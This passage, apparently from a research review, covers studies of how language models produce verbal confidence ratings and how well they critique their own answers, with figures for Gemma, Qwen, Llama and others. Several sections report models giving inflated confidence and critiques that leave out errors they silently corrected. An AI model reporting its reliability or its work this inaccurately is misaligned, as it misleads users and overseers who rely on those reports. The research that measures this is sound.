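The DeepMind researchers repeated parts of the trivia study with a 0-to-100 scale, with mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and with Qwen 2.5 7B. The post-answer token mattered each time, though steering was weaker in Qwen, and the swaps produced only a trend on the general-knowledge questions. They kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so it's unclear whether telling the model to sound unsure would change the early signal or only how the model reports it. There is some evidence that prompts matter, since Gemma's ratings of the same answers correlated at only 0.63 between a prompt with the confidence instructions at the start and one with them at the end.

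Most of these experiments suppressed reasoning, which many current models use by default. The exception was Magistral Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the post-answer token still changed its ratings, but averaging out that token had no effect. Information about confidence built up during the written reasoning and was as strong at the last reasoning token as at the post-answer token. A model like this could therefore get the information from several places, including the post-answer token.

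*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which often reach an answer, write "Wait", and check it again. The models proposed about eight answers per problem on average, although in 87 percent of cases every proposal was the same. The researchers stopped the models after such proposals, asked for a confidence rating, and computed a direction that separated high from low ratings. They then applied this direction after proposals in ordinary reasoning, where the text contained no request for a rating.

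In one of the models, Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word like "Wait" by 36 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22. Something that affects the rating can thus also affect the model's behaviour when nobody has asked for a rating. A different direction, which separated final proposals from earlier ones, controlled backtracking just as well but barely changed the stated confidence. Without steering, stated confidence correlated only weakly with the decision to stop, at 0.15 out of a maximum of 0.59 given how rare final proposals were.

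Work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a model can also retrieve a reasonable confidence signal and still report an inflated number. They traced inflated ratings in their two small models to a group of components in the middle and late layers, which act at the last token of the prompt and push the rating up. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 1 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Steering the components cut the ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. This doesn't show that the ratings became better at picking out mistakes, because lowering every rating would also improve an overconfident model's ECE.

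In Gemma, changing the activations changed the confidence rating while the text stayed the same, so the rating is grounded in an internal state. A match between stated confidence and accuracy wouldn't be enough to show this. The interventions don't establish privileged access, because the model forms that state by reading a question and an answer that any other reader could see. Another model might evaluate the answer equally well.

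The signal may also contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. The researchers tested only whether the signal moves a rating up or down. If they are right that confidence comes from evaluating the finished answer and depends little on the activations that selected it, then a stated confidence carries little information about how the model selected the answer.

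## What the stated number measures: correctness, commitment or habit

A confidence rating can depend on a model's internal state and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma's rating draws on a signal that forms just after the answer, but the rating separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Studies from 2026 offer three explanations. The model may encode information about its accuracy along one direction in its activations, while the stated number depends on a different direction. A small set of components may push the number up. Or the number may measure how likely the model is to keep its answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

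### A separate direction for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, mostly in their base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions. They used one prompt to request only a solution to a problem, and another to have the model rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was that it could solve the problem, with an instruction not to solve it. They also used a joint prompt to request both the solution and the rating.

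Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of right answers as its accuracy on that question. They fitted a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the solution-only prompt. In the base Qwen model, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt did not mention confidence. They fitted another probe to predict stated confidence from the rating-only prompt. On test questions, the best probes explained 55 percent of the variance in accuracy and 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence.

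A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, so its weights form a vector too. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. It would be 1 if the probes pointed the same way, 0 if they were at right angles and −1 if they pointed in opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about when it is likely to be wrong but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

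The cosine alone can't support that conclusion, because two probes at right angles can give almost the same readings. Suppose the activations include two numbers, x and y, that are nearly equal on every question. If one probe reads only x, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads only y, with weights (0, 1), their cosine is zero but their readings are nearly identical. For probes with weights a and b, the covariance of the readings is aᵀΣb, where Σ describes how the activations vary together, and the cosine doesn't take Σ into account. A cosine near zero is also common, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

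The cosine also depends on how researchers fit the directions. They can train a probe, or they can subtract the average activations for low cases from the average for high cases to get a contrastive direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared both methods on a model's failures at medical questions. The contrastive directions had cosines of 0.79 to 0.86 with one another, and the probe directions had cosines of 0.23 to 0.54. Miao and Ungar's results differ in the same way. With the rating-only prompt, their contrastive directions for accuracy and confidence reached a cosine of +0.26.

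An appendix to their paper has better evidence of separation. For accuracy and for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions that predicted the quantity, and then tested what happened when they removed them from the activations:

- Without the ten accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of the variance it had explained.
- Without the ten confidence directions, a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96 percent.
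- Without its own ten directions, either probe explained almost nothing.

They also looked for the combinations of accuracy and confidence directions whose readings correlated most strongly across questions. The strongest correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and peaked at 0.40, so the two signals are largely separate in this model but not independent.

The accuracy signal may also reflect how hard the question is, rather than knowledge of a particular answer. The probe uses activations from before the model answers to predict how often it will be right, and an outside reader might also be able to judge the question's difficulty. The rating-only prompt likewise concerns an answer the model has not yet produced.

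### Asking for an answer and a rating together

With the joint prompt, the cosine between the contrastive directions for confidence and accuracy was negative at every layer, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. With the rating-only prompt, it peaked at +0.26, at layer 21. Miao and Ungar call this change the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that signs of effort in the activations raise the model's confidence when they should lower it, so the model expresses the most confidence on the problems it struggles with.

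However, the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar say they took all activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change. The request to solve the problem or some other difference in the wording might have. The result doesn't conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that DeepSeek's ratings became more informative when it reasoned before giving them.

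Readings along two directions with a negative cosine can still correlate positively, as can readings along perpendicular directions. A negative cosine therefore doesn't mean that the model states higher confidence on problems it is more likely to get wrong. Testing whether joint prompting makes ratings worse would require comparing the ratings with accuracy under both prompts.

### Making the model state the probe's estimate

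Miao and Ungar also changed models' stated confidence by altering their activations. They asked for each rating in eleven ways, ten of which added a note about how confident to be. For example, they told the model in one note that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and in another to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. Adding the resulting vector to Mistral's activations raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65 to 99 percent, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23 percent. Vectors from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia, and vectors from the base models shifted ratings in the versions trained to follow instructions.

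Comparing ratings of the same question removes the effect of its difficulty and leaves mostly the effect of the notes, so the vector may represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure. Steering along the vector shows that it can control the stated number, but not that the model normally sets the number by assessing itself.

Miao and Ungar then combined the two tools by steering the model, on each question, until its average rating was close to the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The result confirms that the activations contain usable information about accuracy. But the estimates came from a probe that the researchers had fitted with an answer key, and the model only stated them, so printing the probe's estimates would have been as informative.

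### Components that inflate the number

Zhao and colleagues, who traced inflated ratings in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to a small group of components, had each model answer a question and then rate its answer from 0 to 99. Just before the model wrote the rating, the researchers measured its preference for high numbers over low ones:

preference = average score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

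The scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. To search for the responsible components, the researchers kept only the cases where this preference fell sharply when the right answer replaced the model's wrong one. In these cases, the models were more confident in their own wrong answer than in the right one.

The researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. In Qwen, the strongest contributors were mostly blocks that process each position separately, in the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads near the middle and several blocks between there and the end. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets.

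The ratings depend on a small fraction of the connections. Keeping only the 3,000 strongest of more than half a million preserved at least 70 percent of the swap's effect, and removing them caused the 74 to 79 percent loss already described. In Qwen, for example, the preference for high numbers fell from 10.05 to 2.13 on PopQA, a set of trivia questions.

It is less clear what the components respond to. In a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated one, and its confidence fell about as much as when they replaced it with the true answer. The drop seems to come from removing the model's own answer, not from supplying the correct one. The components could produce this pattern by raising confidence in whatever the model itself would say, or by responding to how familiar the answer is.

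Besides the circuit, other components influence these ratings. When the researchers ran the same search on cases where the right answer had raised the model's confidence, they found a different set of components, mostly attention heads, that included none of the original top ten. So a right answer can raise the rating through these components, at least on some questions.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the inflating circuit imposes a default of high confidence and fails to pass on the model's real uncertainty. They point out that the circuit is much the same on different sets of questions and overlaps little with the circuit that retrieves facts. In Qwen, the two circuits shared about three of their top ten components. This is good evidence that different components retrieve facts and inflate confidence. It doesn't show that the inflating circuit fails to pass on uncertainty, because a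 component that reports uncertainty well could also sit outside the fact-retrieval circuit and work the same way on every subject.

### Better calibration from a nearly constant rating

The most striking result in the paper is a gain in calibration. On PopQA, the researchers replaced the activations of Llama's top ten components with fixed averages, and the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018. Another measure they used, the Brier score, fell from 0.495 to 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

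Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also penalises a model for giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

Llama's average confidence before the change was about 77 percent. With an ECE of 0.57, that implies it answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly. A model that got 20 percent right and stated 20 percent confidence every time would have an ECE of zero and this Brier score:

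0.20 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.80 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.16

The altered Llama scored 0.161, so its ratings were no better overall than that constant. They were calibrated but did not discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, as in the earlier example of a constant 60 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the components away from high confidence. They could set the strength from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which subtracts the whole difference between the original and swapped prompts.

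| Ratings on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unaltered | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, components set to averages | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama, steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Constant rating of 20% (Llama's accuracy) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Qwen, unaltered | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Constant rating of 17% (Qwen's accuracy) | 0 | 0.141 |

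At strength 0.5, both models' ratings scored slightly better than a constant rating would, so they still carried some information about which answers were right. At strength 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, exactly what a model would score if it got 17 percent of answers right and rated every answer zero. Strong steering seems to have shifted the ratings from one nearly constant value to another.

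The reliability curves, which plot accuracy against stated confidence, moved closer to perfect calibration on PopQA. But if nearly all the ratings are close to 20 percent, most of the data falls at a single point where accuracy is close to stated confidence. The study's calibration measures do not include AUROC. Comparing AUROC before and after the change would show whether the models had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

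The paper's comparison with standard corrections also counts against reading the gain as self-knowledge. Platt scaling, which passes every rating through one fixed curve after the model has given it, brought Llama's ECE on PopQA down to 0.008 without altering the model. No change to the components brought it that low. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a complement to such corrections and do not claim to outperform them.

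### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* tested Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to follow instructions, on short stories. In one example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The model can be certain where the pencil is if the story rules out two boxes, but should express uncertainty if it rules out only one. On the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27 percent when it could say "I don't know", and 80 percent when it gave a rating from 1 to 5.

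The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain, and asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model could reasonably give a 5 if it was sure that the story did not give enough information to answer it.

The researchers used transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer's processing with a larger number of simpler features. They found 20 features that push the model towards words such as "might". When they suppressed these features on stories the model had handled correctly, its expressions of uncertainty fell from 99 percent to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on the certain stories. The researchers infer that this model expresses certainty by default, and expresses uncertainty only when a small group of features overrides this.

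Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only one of 241 overconfident ratings. The model gave "5" an average probability of 95 percent in those 241 cases, and the features could not lower it enough. So an internal signal can affect a model's hedges while having little effect on its numerical ratings.

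### Readiness to stand by an answer

Reporting high confidence by default can explain why a model's ratings are too high on average, but not why it rates one answer higher than another. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind proposes that these differences mainly reflect whether the model is ready to commit to its answer.

Kumaran had models answer a question and, in a separate prompt, rate their answer in one of ten classes. He then showed the model its answer in another prompt and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. He had not mentioned this choice in the rating prompt. For comparison, he used calibrated log-probabilities, the same measure as the calibrated confidence in the earlier study of abstention.

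He then calculated how well each measure predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Gemma 4 31B's ratings on short factual questions had an AUROC of 0.80 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, a gap of +0.26 when calculated from the unrounded values. The ratings predicted what the model was going to do fairly well, but predicted whether it was right barely better than chance. The table gives the gaps for four models without written reasoning, on the factual questions and on a harder set from science and engineering.

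| Model | Ratings, factual | Log-probabilities, factual | Ratings, science | Log-probabilities, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The ratings had a positive gap in all eight cases, from +0.05 to +0.26. Kumaran describes the log-probability gaps as near zero or negative in seven of the eight cases, but two of the gaps were +0.14 and +0.10, so six is a fairer count. The two measures still differ, and the difference held when the prompt changed. The standard prompt included a warning to be careful and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without that warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35 percent of the factual questions instead of 72 percent, but the ratings still predicted whether it abstained better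 than they predicted correctness.

Four models that reason in writing showed the same pattern, with a positive gap for their ratings in 15 of 16 cases and a median of +0.16. Log-probabilities were a less useful comparison for these models, because a model often gives one option nearly all the probability by the time it finishes reasoning. The ratings predicted correctness better than log-probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

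### What remains after removing the evidence for the answer

Even if a rating is purely an estimate of correctness, it can predict whether the model abstains better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If the model abstains whenever its estimate falls below 50 percent, the estimate predicts that decision perfectly, but some answers rated at 70 percent are still wrong.

Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing from each rating the part that log-probabilities could predict:

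leftover = rating − (a + b × calibrated log-probability confidence)

Here a and b are the values that fit best. In the eight cases above, the leftover part of the ratings still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the reverse analysis, the part of the log-probability measure that ratings could not predict had medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness. Part of the rating therefore relates to the model's later choice but, on the whole, not to correctness.

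Kumaran argues that if ratings were noisy estimates of correctness, the leftover would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision to abstain. But that holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If a mistake in the estimate both lowers the rating and makes the model abstain, the leftover will predict the decision without predicting correctness. For example, a model that treated a familiar name as a sign that an answer is right would rate answers with familiar names highly and stand by them, but would be no more accurate on them. We would ordinarily call that a bad estimate of correctness, not a report of readiness to commit.

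The procedure also makes the ratings and decisions more alike. The model produced both while rereading its answer, whereas the log-probabilities came from the run in which it chose that answer. Anything that affects how an answer looks on rereading could align the rating with the decision.

Kumaran's claim is compatible with part of this objection. He does not deny that the ratings are a form of confidence, and says that an estimate can be a form of confidence without matching the truth well. His analysis shows that the part of the rating that log-probabilities do not capture helps little in finding mistakes. It does not determine whether that part represents commitment or a consistent misjudgement that guides commitment.

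### The decision inside Gemma

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations at the post-answer token, before the model saw the request to commit or abstain. A probe for that decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, and a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. The decision probe's readings formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7 percent of the trials, close to the 15.3 percent on which the model abstained.

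Correctness should be harder to predict than the decision, because the model computes its decision from nearly the same text, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. The more informative result is that the decision is nearly settled at this point, and that the activations predict it better than the ratings and log-probabilities combined. The two probes' directions had a cosine of −0.01, which calls for the same caution as Miao and Ungar's result.

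In the same study, the cosine between two steering vectors for Gemma 3 was much higher than the correlation between the measures used to build them. Kumaran built one vector from trials with high and low ratings, and the other from trials with high and low calibrated log-probabilities. The vectors had a cosine of about 0.80, although the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.32 across questions.

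In Gemma 4, the vectors were less alike, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted the decision. Kumaran removed the component of the rating vector that pointed along the log-probability vector, then added or subtracted the rest at the last token of the prompt that asked for the decision. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often than it did without steering. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained.

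Something in the activations that varies with the rating can also change the decision. But the rating vector may still carry some of the same information as log-probabilities, because making two vectors perpendicular does not make the signals behind them independent. The baseline was the model without steering. A vector fitted to scrambled labels, like the one that reproduced most of the effect in Eftekharizadeh's study, would show how much of the change comes from disturbing this part of the activations. Kumaran claims only that the rating and the decision draw on a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

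### How the accounts fit together

The studies differ in ways that could explain some of their disagreements.

| Study | Models examined inside | Training | Rating | Answer present before the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | 7 to 8 billion parameters | mostly base | 0 to 100 | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion, with a repeat at 7 billion | tuned to follow instructions | 0 to 99 | yes, in the same conversation |
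| *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* | 4 billion | tuned | 1 to 5 | no |
| Kumaran | 27 and 31 billion | tuned | ten classes | yes, copied into a new prompt |

An inflating circuit and a commitment signal can coexist in a model. The circuit would set the overall level of the ratings, which affects the ECE, and the commitment signal would produce the differences between answers, which affect the AUROC. Instruction tuning may contribute to the high level. Without steering, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave average ratings of about 60 to 67 percent in Miao and Ungar's main tests, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 88 percent.

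Miao and Ungar's claim that the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it is harder to reconcile with Kumaran's results. His correctness probe did little better than a combination of Gemma 4's ratings and log-probabilities, so the model had little more to report. But the two probes predicted different things. Miao and Ungar's predicted how often a model would get a question right, which depends heavily on the question's difficulty, while Kumaran's predicted whether one particular answer was right. A model may have good information about how hard a question is without having good information about whether its answer is wrong, which is what users need when deciding whether to trust it.

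Changing the stakes would help to separate commitment from a mistaken estimate of correctness. Researchers could show a model its answer and tell it that an error would do either little harm or a great deal. Higher stakes are a reason to abstain, but they don't make the answer less likely to be right. If the model abstained more often when the stakes were higher but its rating stayed the same, the rating would be behaving like an estimate of correctness, even if a poor one. If the rating also fell, it would be measuring commitment. Several of the notes in Miao and Ungar's prompts mention important decisions, but they also tell the model to lower its confidence, so they can't serve as this test.

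Researchers could use the same model to test the inflating circuit. If the circuit only affects the number the model writes, suppressing it should lower the ratings without changing the decisions. If it carries commitment, suppressing it should also make the model abstain more often. Researchers could then keep the question fixed and swap in different answers, including the model's own, to see whether the accuracy direction depends on the answer or only on the question's difficulty.

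## Whether models find errors when asked to critique their own answers

In a critique, unlike a confidence rating, a model has to say what is wrong with an answer. Usually, the model answers a question, looks for mistakes in its answer in response to a second prompt, and uses that critique to revise the answer in response to a third. Some versions combine the last two steps. The model can read its first answer as any other reader could, and could improve it without knowing anything about how it was produced. A revision that corrects a wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model looked inward to find its mistake, although people often conclude that it did.

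### Early gains and the answer key

*Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of self-critique, in which one model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Later work found that some of the reported gains depended on correct-answer labels, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that without such labels, models often failed to improve on reasoning problems and sometimes did worse.

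If researchers use an answer key to decide which answers the model revises, it revises only wrong answers and can't change a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy therefore can't fall, even if the model revises at random. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't select answers this way.

In the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues found no work in which models successfully corrected their answers using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. They also criticised unfair comparisons, such as testing a carefully worded revision prompt against a poor first prompt.

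The pessimistic view still holds in part. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction works less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, especially in smaller models. A critique also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. But newer experiments show large gains on some tasks, so researchers now ask where self-correction works and why.

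### What revision fixes and what it spoils

Stav and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction (revision without outside help) in five models. They used satisfiability problems (SAT), in which a model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that all of the formula's many clauses hold. Finding such a setting is hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

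The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of all questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer, and the second is the percentage on which it made a right answer wrong.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
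| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (2.5 for HLE, 3 elsewhere) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

Mistral Large solved 81 of the 234 satisfiability problems at first. Revision corrected 76 wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent.

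Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 140 right answers to the 400 multiple-choice questions from BBEH. Revision fixed 51 and spoiled 53:

140 + 51 − 53 = 138

Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. It changed 38 percent of its right answers to wrong ones (53 of 140) and corrected 20 percent of its wrong answers (51 of 260). The second figure understates how often it rejected a wrong answer, since it could replace one wrong option with another. Still, a model that can recognise errors should keep most of its right answers.

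Using an answer key to decide which answers a model revises can inflate its accuracy. If Haiku had revised only the answers that a key marked wrong, the same 51 corrections would have raised its accuracy to 47.75 percent, although its critiques would have been no better.

The effect of revision also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a is the accuracy before revision, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

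change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · s

Suppose a model fixes 20 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of its right ones. It gains 9.5 points if it starts at 35 percent accuracy, but loses 4 if it starts at 80 percent. A strong model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it changes to gain anything, and a small gain doesn't mean that it is worse than a weak model at judging its own answers.

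Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers were easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to check answers to each of BBEH's 23 tasks. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision. Revision lowered the score on film recommendation, where answers are hard to check, by 4.3 points. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, whose answers the two models rated harder to check than those of most other tasks. The gains also correlated, at 0.54, with ratings of how much reasoning a task needs.

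### How a model can improve without access

A model can check a satisfiability answer by comparing the formula with the proposed variable assignment, both of which are in the prompt. Any capable reader could do the same, so the gains on these problems are what one would expect from a model that rereads its work. Evidence that a model has access to its internal computation would require it to catch errors in its own answers that another model of similar ability misses.

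A second attempt also gives the model more computation, and Stav and colleagues compared the revised answer with only a single first answer. Their revision prompt for satisfiability problems also told the model to check the clauses one by one, which the first prompt did not. A fairer comparison would include that instruction in both prompts. To match the amount of computation, researchers can also compare the revised answer with the most common of several independent answers.

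Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found signs that models solve a problem again instead of locating their mistake. Li gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. When asked whether the solutions were correct, Claude 3 Haiku called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions incorrect. When asked to verify and correct them, it corrected 43, including at least 28 that it had not called incorrect. GPT-3.5 called 137 of its 168 wrong solutions incorrect but corrected only 45. Its high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions incorrect, whether or not they are. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

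Luck can also raise accuracy. Stav and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness, but the revision prompt is different text and can still change an answer for reasons unrelated to any error. On the HLE questions, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5 to 20 percent, a statistically significant gain, yet it changed 17 of its 27 right answers to wrong ones. When a model starts below chance, even random changes help. If a model got 13.5 percent right on questions with five options, then always switched to one of the other four at random, it would lose all its right answers but fix a quarter of its wrong ones, which would bring it to 21.6 percent. DeepSeek's gain is therefore weak evidence that its critiques found real errors. Researchers can test for luck by counting the right answers that become wrong and by adding a control in which the model answers again without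 writing a critique.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, made critique easier by giving eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the right answer along with their own faulty reasoning. Each model had to write a hint that would help it solve the problem without revealing the answer, and then try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Part of that gain may be luck, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so their accuracy could not fall. Successful and unsuccessful hints also shared many of the same keywords. Being given the right answer evidently isn't enough for these models to write a useful account of their mistake.

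### The same error from someone else

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models respond differently to an error depending on who seems to have made it. The model is asked, for example, what 1 + 1 is. In one condition, Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. In the other, the user's message contained the same false statement. Tsui called the resulting gap the self-correction blind spot:

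blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time when the user makes the error, but 21 percent when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without further training. Every test item contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

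A model that lets an error stand may therefore still be able to recognise it. Recognising the error doesn't require privileged access, because the model corrects the user's error from the text alone. The blind spot also can't show that a model lacks access to how it made a mistake, because the model didn't make these mistakes; Tsui placed them in its reply. The two conditions also invite different behaviour, since a user's message calls for a response, but nobody asked the model to check the reply it was continuing.

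Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others, whoever appeared to have made them. The 4.3 to 10.8 percent range is more relevant than the 64.5 percent figure to somebody deciding whether to rely on self-critique.

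Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction data Tsui examined, the median example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets of examples written by reasoning models, the median numbers of these words were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Models trained to reason before answering had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5 percent figure does not apply to the many current models that work this way.

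Tsui studied two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a direction in their activations that separates an error in the model's own reply from the same error in a user's message. Steering the models towards the "user" side made them correct more of the errors in their own replies, while steering with random vectors of the same length mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly through some other mechanism.

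Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation with a serious flaw. They define a number ρ that measures how much an error grows as the model keeps writing, and claim that the blind spot occurs when ρ is at least 1. By their account, a word like "Wait" helps if the size of its effect exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ). But this threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so a word with any effect would remove the blind spot. Tsui found that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait".

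### Correcting an error without naming it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to check that reasoning and identify any errors. In other trials, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output, or an entry in the model's stored memory.

Llama 3.3 70B never identified the error in 30 mathematics problems when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning. When the claim also appeared as a memory, the model identified the error in 87 percent of the problems. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels significantly increased how often the model identified the error. These rates don't apply to errors in general, because the researchers had selected problems on which the models didn't flag the error when nobody asked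 for an audit.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-72B. Setting the repeated claim apart with brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone, raised the rate from 17 percent to between 33 and 40 percent, and labelling the claim as a memory raised the rate to 70 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check the claim but have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something they can single out and reject.

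The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Changing the label had a large effect on whether they named the error, but no significant effect on their final answers. A critique can thus omit an error that the model has already worked around. When the researchers replaced the audit instruction with a general warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen named the error in 3 percent of cases, down from 17 percent.

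### Reviewing in a new session

A user can paste a model's answer into a new conversation, which makes it look like someone else's and discards the activations from when the model wrote it. If self-critique relied on those activations, it should get worse in the new conversation.

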